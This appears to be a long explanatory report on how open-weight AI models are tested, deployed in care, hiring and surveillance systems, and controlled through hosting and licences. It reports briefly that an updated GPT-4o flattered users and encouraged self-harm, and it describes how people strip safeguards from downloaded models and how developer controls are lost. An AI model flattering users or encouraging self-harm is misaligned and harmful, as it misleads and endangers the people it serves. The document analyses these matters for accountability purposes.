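At least one British council uses Whisper in a system that affects people. According to Newcastle City Council's *Magic Notes*, an entry in the UK government's public records of algorithmic tools, adult social care staff use a tool that relies on Deepgram, a commercial service, to transcribe conversations, with Whisper as a backup. An OpenAI language model then writes the summary. If a resident finds a false sentence in her case notes, any of the three could have introduced it. She can learn from the entry which systems the tool uses, which is more than most people can find out, but only the tool's logs could show whether Deepgram or Whisper transcribed her conversation.

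### Job applicants and care records

In hiring, researchers used open models because they were open. Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). GeekWire identifies the makers as Salesforce, Contextual AI and Mistral. Embedding models turn a document into a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two documents are. An employer could use one to rank résumés by how closely they match a job description.

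Wilson and Caliskan took more than 500 public résumés and 500 job descriptions in nine occupations, and added 120 first names associated with white or Black men or women to the résumés. A fair model would give the same résumé a similar rank under any name. They found that the models significantly preferred the names associated with white people in 85.1% of cases. The models preferred the women's names in only 11.1%. Wilson said in Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds* that Black men had the worst outcomes.

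No applicant lost a job in this experiment, and the researchers did not test an employer's system. According to the University of Washington (2024), where they worked, many hiring systems are proprietary, so the team could only approximate them. Applicants who suspected discrimination could cite the study when asking an employer to investigate. To show that the study applied to them, they would need to know that the employer used one of these models and how the employer chose from the ranked list.

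More recent models behave differently. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested thirteen language models on yes-or-no résumé decisions. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old closed model, significantly favoured white or male candidates. DeepSeek-V3.1, which is open-weight, approved women 2.12 percentage points more often than men. These models work differently from the embedding models of 2024, so the result does not show that employers still using those older models screen fairly. Open models also still show bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six of them play job seekers of different races. When playing Black job seekers, the models showed the least interest in advertisements with subtly exclusionary wording. An audit that varied only the names on résumés would not detect this bias.

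Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took the care records of 617 older people from a London council and made a second version of each with the person's gender swapped. He had Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma summarise both versions. Llama 3's summaries showed no differences by gender. Gemma's summaries emphasised men's health problems more and downplayed women's needs more often.

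This result is useful to a council choosing between the two models, and a researcher who has downloaded the weights can obtain it without sending anyone's care records to an AI company. It may also matter a great deal to a woman whose care depends on such a summary. But Rickman tested the base models and did not establish which model any council used, so the woman would have to find out whether Gemma wrote her summary and then compare it with her full record.

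### Testing the finished product

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial AI scribes, which turn consultations into clinical notes, rather than base models. They did not have access to the weights. They gave the scribes 142 consultations, none with real patients, and collected 565 notes. An AI model then searched the notes for errors, and a panel of models tried to refute each important one. After this, 618 findings remained, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one.

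Two of the three scribes described physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. Other errors involved allergies, medication and invented patient identities. A physician on the team confirmed 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an outside clinician confirmed all 12 in another sample.

The 31.3% figure depends heavily on how strict the reviewers were. On a sample of the notes, the share with a confirmed failure ranged from 28% to 97% under different standards. The scribes also had no version numbers, so a clinic can't tell whether its past notes came from the versions that Fox and colleagues tested. With the weights of each component, Fox and colleagues might have traced a false examination in a note to the transcriber or the summariser. Even so, a patient can learn more about her notes from their results than from any test of Whisper alone.

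| Test | What the testers ran | Base model or deployed system | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | Whisper, through OpenAI's service | Base model | Research interviews |
| Mei and colleagues | Whisper and five closed services | Base model, for Whisper | Research interviews |
| Aparin and colleagues | Whisper's weights | Base model | Clips without speech |
| Wilson and Caliskan | Three open embedding models | Base models | Public résumés under assigned names |
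| Rickman | Llama 3 and Gemma | Base models | Real care records, half with gender swapped |
| Fox and colleagues | Three scribes on the market | Deployed products | Consultations without real patients |

None of these tests is known to have corrected anyone's record, partly because of how they are designed. Testers need material that they may lawfully use and that has a known right answer, so they work with archives and actors rather than with patients or applicants who are waiting for a decision.

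Rebecca Green, an Australian patient, did get a correction. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) reports that she read a letter from her urologist to her family doctor that falsely described her as taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms. She was receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared that the error could affect her case. After she complained, the urologist apologised and corrected the letter. The urologist could not establish how the error occurred, though she suspected the dictation or transcription. Green had no access to any model, but she had the letter, knew it was wrong, and had a doctor who was willing to listen.

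In England, too, patients are often the ones who notice errors by AI scribes. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports warnings from Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. In one case, a scribe dropped the word "null" from a test result, so the patient was told they had nerve damage, which the test had ruled out. The health service uses 27 different scribes, and the medicines regulator has classified none of them as a medical device. Patients can catch such errors only if they see the note and know enough to doubt it. CARE (2026), a British campaign group, describes false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official social care records, which the people concerned may never read.

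### Who can afford to look

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model that is available from one that is accessible. Publishing the weights makes a model available, but whether someone can use it depends on their money, hardware and technical skill, and on whether the model suits the task, for example by handling their language.

The memory needed to load a model is easy to estimate. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up

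70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 140 billion bytes, or 140 GB

before it processes any input. Solaiman and colleagues put the total for running a model about 20% higher, which makes 168 GB. They price an Nvidia H100 processor, which has 80 GB of memory, at about 25,000 dollars. Two would hold the weights with little to spare, so a tester would want three, at 75,000 dollars plus a server. Llama 3.1's largest version, with 405 billion weights, needs at least eleven.

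These prices are from early 2025, and renting costs much less for a short test. A tester can also halve the memory needed by storing each weight in 8 bits, but the result is a slightly different model. A large version of Whisper is much smaller, with 1.55 billion weights that take up about 3.1 GB at 16 bits. An ordinary laptop can hold that, so hardware is not the obstacle to testing it.

Good test material and people's time are harder to get. Koenecke told Healthcare Brew (2024) that audits take time and resources because researchers have to find new data to test with. *Careless Whisper* depended on an existing archive of recordings and transcripts from hundreds of people, and the researchers still had to check the suspicious transcripts by hand. Fox and colleagues used AI models for most of this work, which makes a large audit feasible for a small team, but they needed clinicians to check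 the models' judgement.

Auditors also have to decide what counts as an error, and most do so without asking the people affected. Mei and colleagues asked people with aphasia how a transcript should treat their hesitations and repeated words. Only six people answered, and all of them preferred the version that removed these, because it best reflected what they had meant to say. The choice changed the ranking of the services, with Whisper beating Amazon's when the auditors kept most of the hesitations and losing to it when they took them out.

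Journalists can find out where a faulty model is in use, which can't be learned from the weights. Associated Press reporters connected a laboratory finding to named hospitals and got the vendor to explain what happened to the audio. This work also needs funding. The Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism, helped pay for the 2024 and 2026 audits of speech recognition.

NGOs and watchdogs hear from the people affected, and those that collect complaints can tell testers which errors to look for. They may still have to hire someone who can run the model. According to CARE, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, found that 85 local authorities used AI transcription in social care. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, written for the institute, Parker (2026) says the tools could give social workers much more time with people but need regulation, testing and guidance.

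Public defenders, who represent people too poor to pay for a lawyer, start with a particular client's case. Koenecke and colleagues warn that an invented phrase in the transcript of a prison phone call could count against someone who never said it. A defender who doubts such a transcript can ask the court to order the prosecution to hand over the recording, which journalists and researchers cannot do, and then listen to it. The weights become useful if the prosecution says the audio is unclear, because an expert can run it through the same version of Whisper many times and show that the damaging sentence appears in some transcripts but not others. An office with hundreds of cases and no engineer may never run that test.

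Open weights give testers some legal protection. A researcher who tests a hosted service uses the company's computers under its terms, which may forbid the test. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also makes some unauthorised access to computers a crime, and uncertainty over what counts can deter people from testing. A researcher who runs a downloaded model on her own machine avoids most of this risk if she follows the licence. She still has to follow privacy law if she uses real patients' recordings, and a vendor she names may threaten to sue. To test whether a hospital's AI scribe has the fault she found in Whisper, she needs permission from the hospital or the vendor.

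## What happens when open components are built into surveillance systems?

Engineers often build surveillance systems partly from published code and weights. A woman whose face a street camera has compared with a police watch list gets no document and may never learn of the comparison, whereas a patient can ask her clinic for the note that an AI scribe wrote about her. People who have managed to limit surveillance systems have mostly relied on privacy law, or on a company that could cut off its customer.

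### From a camera to an alert

A system that looks for wanted people in a crowd works in stages. A detection model finds the faces in each frame of video. Tracking software links a face from one frame to the next, so that a woman who takes ten seconds to cross a square counts as one person. A recognition model turns her face into a list of numbers, and the system compares that list with the one stored for each wanted person. If her list is similar enough to one of those, an officer gets an alert. Other systems count people, recognise actions or follow vehicles, according to *Horizontal Review on Video Surveillance for Smart Cities*.

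A common measure of similarity is

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b)

where a and b are the two lists of numbers. Real models use hundreds of numbers per face, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the passer-by's face becomes (0.6, 0.8) and a wanted woman's is (0.8, 0.6). Both lists have length 1, so the similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. With a threshold of 0.95 the officer gets an alert, and with a threshold of 0.97 he doesn't.

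The number of false alerts depends on the length of the watch list as much as on the threshold. Suppose the model wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. If 20,000 people cross the square each day and the list has 250 names, the system makes 5 million comparisons and produces about five false alerts. If one wanted person also walks past, at best one alert in six is correct. If the police extend the list to 25,000 names, the same model produces about 500 false alerts a day.

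Systems that monitor social media have a similar structure. Software gathers posts and discards the irrelevant ones, a language model translates or classifies the rest, and someone receives a report.

| Stage | Video system | Social media system | Often public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather | Cameras record a place | Software copies posts and comments | The software, sometimes; the recordings and copies, rarely |
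| Select | Models find and track people | Filters pick out relevant posts | Yes |
| Analyse | A model turns faces into numbers | A language model classifies or summarises | Yes |
| Compare | Watch list and threshold | Topics, names and instructions | No |
| Respond | An officer stops someone or ignores the alert | An agency acts on the report or files it | No |

The last two rows largely determine what happens to a person, and there the operator makes the choices.

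Developers have been able to download the middle stages for years. In 2015 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released OpenFace, a face recognition program based on research that Google had published. The Next Web (2015) reported that, according to the researchers, it could recognise someone in real time from ten reference photos. They had trained it on public photo collections far smaller than those of private companies.

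### From research papers to surveillance patents

Much of this technology began as openly published research. In a 2025 Nature study, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues analysed more than 19,000 papers from one computer vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. According to the publisher's summary in Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, the number of papers that contributed to surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. The United States and China produced by far the most such papers.

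The researchers also closely read a random subset of 100 papers and patents, in which 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans. Many papers called people "objects", which Myra Cheng, one of the researchers, thinks makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences. She said this in 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, which covered an earlier version of the study.

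These figures measure what researchers and inventors worked on, not how many systems anyone installed. Part of the fivefold rise in the count reflects the growth of the field, since the conference published far more papers in the 2010s than in the 1990s. Extracting data about humans also has many uses other than spying, such as helping a car detect pedestrians.

Still, the study suggests that withholding weights would not have kept these methods from the surveillance industry, since a company can build its own model from a paper. The researchers could trace the methods only because patents cite the work they draw on, and a police contractor that downloads a model leaves no comparable public record.

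### Clearview AI's code and photographs

Clearview AI, an American company founded in 2017, sells a search engine for faces. A police officer uploads a photo of a stranger, and the app returns other photos of that person from the internet, with links to the pages they came from. One founder, Hoan Ton-That, had previously made Facebook quizzes and an app that added Donald Trump's hair to photos of people.

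Clearview's founders started with open-source tools, according to Daily Maverick (2023), though they reportedly improved the search a great deal later. New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill said at UVA Law that Ton-That's move from phone games to Clearview "speaks to the power of open-source technology". She calls what Clearview did an ethical rather than a technological breakthrough. Google and Facebook had already built similar tools and withheld them. In Fresh Air's *Exposing the secretive company at the forefront of facial recognition technology*, Hill says Google's then chairman described it as the one technology the company had built and decided to withhold.

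For some years, then, people were safer from strangers with cameras because two companies kept their models closed, and public code helped end that protection. The code was not enough by itself. Police had used face recognition since the early 2000s, but they searched mugshots and perhaps driving licence photos. Clearview added photos of the general public, including children and people who had never dealt with the police. Its database held 3 billion photos when Hill learned of it in 2019 and about 30 billion by September 2023.

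Searching a bigger database produces more false matches. If a model wrongly matched only one in a billion pairs of strangers, a search of 30 billion photos would still return about 30 photos of the wrong people on average.

People in the database could not have used the public code to challenge Clearview, because hardly any of them knew the company existed. It became known after a researcher requested records from Atlanta's police department and passed them to the journalist Kashmir Hill. Clearview then set an alert on Hill's face, and when officers ran her photo to show her how the app worked, the company called and told them not to talk to her. Officers were using free trials in real cases. Hill told Hendrix (2023), in *Your Face Belongs to Us*, that Clearview sent its algorithm to the US standards institute for an accuracy test only years later.

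### What people got from Clearview

The most successful challenges relied on a 2008 Illinois statute, the Biometric Information Privacy Act, which forbids private companies from collecting a person's biometric data, such as the geometry of her face, without her written consent. She can sue for at least $1,000 if the violation is negligent and at least $5,000 if it is reckless or intentional. She has to show that the company took her face data without permission, but she doesn't need to know which model it used or show that the model made a mistake.

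The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under this law in 2020. In the settlement two years later, Clearview agreed not to sell its database of faces to private companies or individuals. It could still sell to law enforcement, and it has. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists a September 2025 pre-award document for Clearview from the investigations arm of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, and a February 2026 statement of work from the US border agency. The settlement therefore did little for immigrants who fear these agencies.

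In 2023 Hill listed California, Connecticut, Virginia and Colorado as states whose privacy laws let residents see what data Clearview held on them and ask the company to delete it. Privacy regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia found that Clearview had acted illegally, and some fined it. Clearview stopped doing business in Europe, but as of September 2023 it had paid none of the fines and still had Europeans' photos in its database.

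People who wanted money have fared worse. Eleven lawsuits from around the country ended up before one federal judge in Chicago. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the parties agreed to an unusual settlement that would give US residents whose faces were in the database the value of a 23% stake in the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois approved the deal in March 2025 in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*. It valued the stake at $51.75 million, based on an estimate that the whole company was worth $225 million.

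The class would be paid only if Clearview went public, merged or was sold, or if a court-appointed settlement master raised the money earlier. The master could sell the class's rights to someone else or, until September 2027, demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval. Lawyers would take 39.1% of the fund, leaving about 31.5 million dollars based on the estimated value. If 100,000 people had claimed from Illinois, 150,000 from California, New York and Virginia, and 250,000 from elsewhere, the agreed allocation would give them a total of 2 million shares, each worth just under 16 dollars.

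| Where the claimant lived | Shares | Payment in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 10 | $158 |
| California, New York or Virginia | 5 | $79 |
| Any other state | 1 | $16 |

The shares reflected the strength of each state's law. Clearview had treated faces from Ohio and Illinois the same way, but the people in Ohio had much weaker claims.

Nobody can collect even these sums under the current deal, because a federal appeals court vacated its approval on 13 July 2026 and sent the case back (Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, 2026, *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement*). None of the eight original class representatives had agreed to the settlement, so the lead lawyers had replaced them with four others, all from the favoured states. The court held that people in the rest of the country needed their own representative and lawyer, especially for benefits it called "meager" (Law360,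 *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*). It rejected the other objections that the value of the stake was too uncertain and that the deal did not order Clearview to change its conduct.

### Operation "Peer Review"

In February 2025 OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, whose users were working on a tool to monitor social media in other countries. OpenAI named the group "Peer Review" because its members promoted and reviewed surveillance tools. One of the company's investigators said in The New York Times' *OpenAI Uncovers Evidence of A.I.-Powered Chinese Surveillance Tool* (2025) that this was the first AI-powered surveillance tool of its kind the company had uncovered.

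OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) reports that some of the users had ChatGPT write sales pitches for a "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the pitches, the tool would search posts on X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit for discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls to attend human rights demonstrations, and pass its findings to the Chinese authorities. Users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that the findings had gone to embassies, and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. Others had it translate and analyse screenshots, including announcements of protests for the rights of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China.

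One user asked ChatGPT to debug the code that seemed to run the tool. The model that appeared most often in this code was llama3.1:8b, a version of Meta's open-weight Llama with about 8 billion weights. The code ran it through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. When compressed to 4 bits per weight, as is common, the model takes up about 4 GB, so it fits on an ordinary laptop.

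OpenAI discovered a surveillance tool built on Meta's Llama only because the tool's developers had asked OpenAI's models for help with their code. OpenAI saw no sign that the tool itself ran on OpenAI's models. It could read what the developers had typed and close their accounts, but it couldn't stop them from using Llama.

As Llama's developer, Meta could not see what the tool's makers asked their copy of the model, and it could not delete that copy. To accuse someone of breaching Llama's licence, Meta would first have to find out who they were. But Meta also owned Facebook and Instagram, and the tool needed posts from both, so Meta could look for accounts that copied posts in bulk and block them. Platforms have this power no matter who made the language model, and they have used it sparingly. After Hill exposed Clearview, Facebook and others sent the company letters telling it to stop copying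 their photos and to delete those it had. By 2023 none of them had sued, and as far as Hill knew, Clearview had deleted nothing.

Neither company could establish whether the tool ever worked. OpenAI could not confirm the claims in the sales pitches and did not know whether, how or where anyone had deployed the code. It said a full assessment would need information from others, including whoever operated the open models.

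A Uyghur activist in Munich who read OpenAI's account would learn that someone had probably built a tool to find people like her. She could announce protests in private groups instead of public posts, though fewer people would come, or she could warn the German police. She could also download the same version of Llama and test it on her own posts. But the posts it flagged would depend on the tool's instructions, which OpenAI had seen but did not publish. If she found that the model misinterpreted her posts, she would have nobody to complain to, and a correction would only help the people watching her.

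She is probably less likely to get a similar warning now, because open-weight models have become good enough for the makers of such a tool to debug it on their own machines, where OpenAI can't see them.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A company that hosts a customer's system can withdraw the service, as Microsoft did in 2025. On 6 August that year the Guardian, working with two Israeli publications, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to Amnesty International, the system collected, stored, replayed and analysed millions of civilian calls from Gaza and the West Bank.

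Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review and hired a law firm to conduct it. It said its standard terms of service prohibited this kind of use. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that Microsoft had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services (Reuters, in Dawn, *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review*, 2025).

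Microsoft could do this because the unit depended on its computers under a contract that banned mass surveillance. But Microsoft did not discover the problem itself. Smith writes in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers examined Microsoft's financial statements, emails and other business records, and never looked at the customer's content. He thanks the Guardian, whose sources knew things that Microsoft could not find out without breaking its privacy commitments. OpenAI caught Peer Review because it could see what its users typed. A host's promise not to look at its customers' data protects people such as a hospital's patients, but it also means the host has to learn about abuses from someone else.

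The withdrawal came too late to stop the unit from keeping the recordings. Unit 8200 appears to have moved them out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the first article, seven weeks before Smith's announcement. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to the Guardian report quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper. Microsoft continued to do cybersecurity work for Israel and to supply other products to the defence ministry. Smith mentioned no plan to notify the people whose calls the unit had recorded or to have the recordings deleted.

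If the unit had analysed the calls with an open-weight model on its own servers, Microsoft would have had no AI service to withdraw. But a host can also switch off an open model that runs on its machines, so the power to intervene comes mainly from hosting the system, whether or not the weights are public. Storing millions of recordings takes a lot of equipment, and a provider that rents out this equipment can cut off the customer. The makers of Peer Review needed very little equipment by comparison and used their own laptops, so no host could cut them off.

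### What outsiders can measure

Open components give outsiders one substantial advantage. If police use a public face recognition model, anyone can measure, without asking the police, how often it mistakes one person for another.

This takes many comparisons, because a good model makes few mistakes, but the photos are reusable. A collection of n photos, each of a different person, gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs of strangers, so 2,450 photos give

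2,450 × 2,449 / 2 ≈ 3 million pairs

If the model confused none of these pairs, a tester could be roughly 95% confident that its false match rate is below one in a million, though the true uncertainty is larger because the pairs share photos. The computer processes each photo only once, and comparing the results is simple arithmetic. The tester can then repeat the test for elderly people or for women with darker skin, and at every threshold the police might choose. A vendor that sells access to a closed model may charge for each search, or return only the matches above its own threshold.

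Outside testing has already improved face recognition. Early developers had trained and tested it mostly on white men. Joy Buolamwini and other researchers showed that it worked less well on women and people with darker skin, and Hill reports that the industry responded by training its models on more diverse faces. Buolamwini's best-known tests didn't require public weights because they used commercial services that were open to paying customers. Outsiders usually can't buy access to a police system, though, so public weights might be their only way to run such a test on a model that only the police use.

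Better models did not by themselves end racial disparities in policing. In The Markup's *Face Scanning and the Freedom to "Be Stupid In Public"* (2023), Hill said that everyone then known to have been wrongfully arrested because of face recognition was Black. She attributed this partly to police using such tools more on Black people.

Laboratory results may also differ from results on the street. In a police control room in Miami, Hill saw one camera that could zoom in on people from a hotel roof and others whose pictures were too grainy for any algorithm. *Crime forecasting*, a review of computer vision in policing, cites research in which accuracy fell from 90% on simpler test material to 60% on complex material. A tester with the weights can blur her photos to imitate a bad camera, but she has to guess how bad the camera is.

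With the weights, researchers can also study countermeasures, such as software that alters a photo before someone posts it to make the face harder for a model to recognise. They can check whether the protection works on the public model and whether it also works on others. Surveillance companies can read the same research and retrain their models, but the photos already posted will not change. No one can alter the photos that Clearview copied years ago. Simple disguises are unreliable too. PimEyes, a face search engine open to the public, identified a colleague of Hill's from a photo in which she wore a Covid mask. PimEyes also lets people opt out of its results, which may protect them better than a mask.

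A model's error rate describes its performance over many comparisons, but an arrested person has to disprove one particular match. Police arrested Randal Reid, a Black man from the Atlanta area, on a warrant from Louisiana, a state he had never visited. Clearview had matched him to a man who bought designer handbags with a stolen credit card. He spent about a week in jail. His lawyer viewed security video from one of the shops and saw that the suspect only resembled Reid. A detective eventually admitted that police had used face recognition. Reid sent photos and a video of his face to the police, and prosecutors dropped the charges. A high error rate for the model might have helped him argue that police should never have relied on the match, but the video evidence proved that they had the wrong man.

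Many people object to surveillance that identifies them correctly. Madison Square Garden's owner used face recognition at its New York venues to keep out lawyers whose firms were suing it. Guards stopped one of them as she took her daughter's Girl Scout troop to a Christmas show at Radio City Music Hall. The system had recognised her correctly, so testing its error rate would not have helped her get in. Hill says the company doesn't use face recognition at its Chicago theatre because Illinois law prevents it.

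## Who can stop a harmful use once the weights are public?

A developer that publishes weights gives up most of its ability to stop harmful uses. Microsoft could cut off Unit 8200 because the unit used Microsoft's servers, but nobody could cut off the makers of Peer Review, who ran Llama themselves. Licences, hosting sites and regulators can restore some of that ability, mainly against organisations that a victim can identify. They help much less against someone who makes sexual deepfakes at home.

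### Control over a server and control over a file

A developer that runs a model on its own servers handles every request. It can keep records, block some requests, close an account, replace the model overnight or switch it off. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) identifies which safety measures in an earlier framework depend on the developer running the model, and so are lost when other people run the published weights. It comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same losses.

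| Lever | Model on the developer's servers | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | The developer can keep them | They exist only if whoever runs the model keeps them |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer runs them | Whoever runs the model can switch them off |
| Account bans | The developer can close an account | There is no account to close |
| Updates | Everyone gets the new version | Only people who install it get it |
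| Shutdown | The service ends | The developer can only stop offering the download |

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released later that year.

The weights are an ordinary file. A copy works as well as the original and can run without an internet connection, so the developer cannot refuse a request. If the developer deletes its download page, copies on other sites and private disks still work. It also doesn't know everyone who has the weights, because people can get copies from each other.

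Casper and colleagues report more than 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Many of these downloads were probably automatic or repeated. But if OpenAI asked everyone to delete the model and 99.9% of one month's copies disappeared, about 3,000 would remain, and anyone with one of them could spread the model again.

Users also don't need to know how to remove a model's safeguards themselves. Tse and colleagues point out that one capable team can remove them and publish the result for everyone else. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss and thousands of uncensored models on Hugging Face.

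An affected person never had any of the powers listed in the table. If Town A used a hosted model, the claimant could ask the provider to ban the town, but the provider could ignore her, and a ban would not restore her payment. When the weights are public, she loses the chance that a company would act on her behalf.

### What licences forbid, and who can enforce them

Most developers publish weights under a licence, and some licences prohibit harmful uses. Normally, only whoever granted the licence can sue a user for breaking it.

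Meta's licence for Llama includes an acceptable use policy that forbids discrimination and other unlawful or harmful conduct in providing jobs, credit, housing and "other economic benefits". If Town A ran Llama and treated one group of claimants unlawfully, Meta could end the town's licence, and the town would then have to delete the model. The claimant can report the town to Meta, which provides an email address for this purpose. But she can't make Meta spend money on suing the town, and even if Meta sued and won, the town could switch to another model.

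Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, are standard licences that forbid similar uses. The one released with the image generator Stable Diffusion forbids fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights, a ban that would probably cover Town A's automatic suspensions. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must impose the same restrictions on the next user. The licence also reserves the licensor's right to restrict misuse remotely, but the licensor has no practical way to do this once the model is on someone else's computer.

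The Hippocratic License, which the software developer Coraline Ada Ehmke launched in 2019, forbids uses that violate human rights. Its third version is meant to let some outsiders enforce it, chiefly people harmed in a licensee's supply chain. It comes closer than the other licences to giving affected people a claim of their own, but a benefits claimant is not part of the town's supply chain. Major AI developers have not adopted the licence.

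The GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL) does not forbid any particular use. It requires anyone who modifies a program and lets people use it over a network to offer those users the modified source code. Ultralytics publishes its popular YOLO models, which detect objects in video, under this licence. If a security firm modified YOLO and sold access to it online, it would have to offer the code to its customers, but not to the people filmed by those customers' cameras, because they are not users.

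| Licence | Relevant term | Who can enforce it | What an affected person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Forbids listed uses | Meta | Report a breach |
| RAIL | Forbids listed uses, including by later recipients | The licensor, and perhaps anyone who passed the model on | Ask one of them to act |
| Hippocratic, version 3 | Forbids human rights violations | The licensor and some harmed outsiders | Sue, if she is one of those outsiders |
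| AGPL | Gives network users the modified code | Copyright holders, and perhaps users | Usually nothing |

Another problem with licences is that lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, since a training program sets them rather than a person. If it doesn't, the licence may bind only people who agreed to it, and someone who got the file from a friend may have agreed to nothing.

Still, a determined licensor can enforce a licence. In 2004 the German programmer Harald Welte founded gpl-violations.org to pursue companies that used free software without publishing their code, as the GNU General Public License (GPL) requires. Welte took companies to court and helped establish that the licence is enforceable, according to Rijo (2026), in *Harald Welte wins European SFS Award*. A speaker at the award ceremony said this work made possible OpenWrt, a free operating system for routers.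 Welte had a strong personal interest in free software, and a claimant would need a licensor that cared as much about how towns treat her.

### A television buyer in court

A pending American lawsuit may settle whether someone who is not a party to a licence can enforce it. In 2018 the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit, bought a Vizio smart television. According to the Conservancy's page on the case, it wanted to develop a version of the operating system that didn't track viewers to show them advertisements. The television runs on Linux, which is licensed under version 2 of the GPL. The Conservancy asked Vizio for the source code, considered the responses inadequate, and sued in 2021.

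Copyright holders brought all the earlier American cases on this version of the licence, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The Conservancy is suing as a customer. It argues that Vizio has a contract with the developers whose software it used, and that this contract is meant to benefit whoever buys the device. In a recorded talk, *The story of the Vizio lawsuit*, a Conservancy staff member says the organisation wants a court to order Vizio to hand over the code and is not asking for money.

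The court decided in December 2023 that copyright law did not rule out the contract claim (DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024)). In February 2026 the judge found the question of buyers' rights unsettled and left it for a jury (Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*). The jury will also have to consider the separate argument that Vizio promised the code directly in a menu on the television. PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial* gave 10 August 2026 as the trial's start date. On 13 November Rijo still described the licence as central to the lawsuit and mentioned no verdict.

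The Conservancy lost on one point in December 2025, when the judge ruled that the licence does not oblige Vizio to let buyers reinstall modified software on their televisions. The Conservancy considers the ruling irrelevant and says it never argued that a modified television must keep working. Under the ruling, a buyer could win access to the code and still be unable to change what her television does.

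A victory would help someone like the claimant only indirectly. The GPL promises code to people who receive the software, and she has received only a letter. A trial court's decision also would not bind other courts. But the reasoning might be useful to her if Town A used Llama, because California law governs Llama's licence too. Under California law, an outsider can enforce a contract only if, among other conditions, the parties had a motivating purpose of benefiting her. The claimant could argue that the licence's ban on discrimination in economic benefits exists to protect people like her. The town could reply that the ban exists to protect Meta's reputation, and a court might well agree.

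### Sexual deepfakes

Suppose a teacher learns that someone has used AI to turn her photo from the school website into a sexual image. Several people and companies may have contributed, and she can approach them in different ways.

| Stage | Who controls it | What she can try | What she can't reach this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of an image model | The developer | Ask for better safeguards in the next version | Copies of the current one |
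| Further training for sexual images | The person who trains it; the hosting site | Ask the site to remove the model | Private copies |
| A "nudification" app | The app's operator | Complain to a regulator | Models that people run themselves |
| Creation of the image | The person who makes it | Go to the police or sue | Anyone she can't identify |
| Publication | The website or social network | Ask it to remove the image | Copies elsewhere |

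Casper and colleagues cite evidence that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. A model's developer may have forbidden this use in the licence and built in a filter, but the person who modified the model could ignore the licence and delete the filter.

Widder and co-authors (2022) studied the volunteer developers of an open-source deepfake tool. They distinguish between harms caused by how developers build a system and harms caused by how people use it. Openness helps more with the first kind, because a volunteer who notices, for example, that the software works badly on darker skin can fix it. But volunteers have no such control over a stranger who uses the software to make pornography, and an open-source licence can't forbid that use. *Policy or Community?* (Kang, Lin and Hwang, 2026) cites this and related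 research for the view that accountability for harmful uses becomes spread out and displaced among the many people involved.

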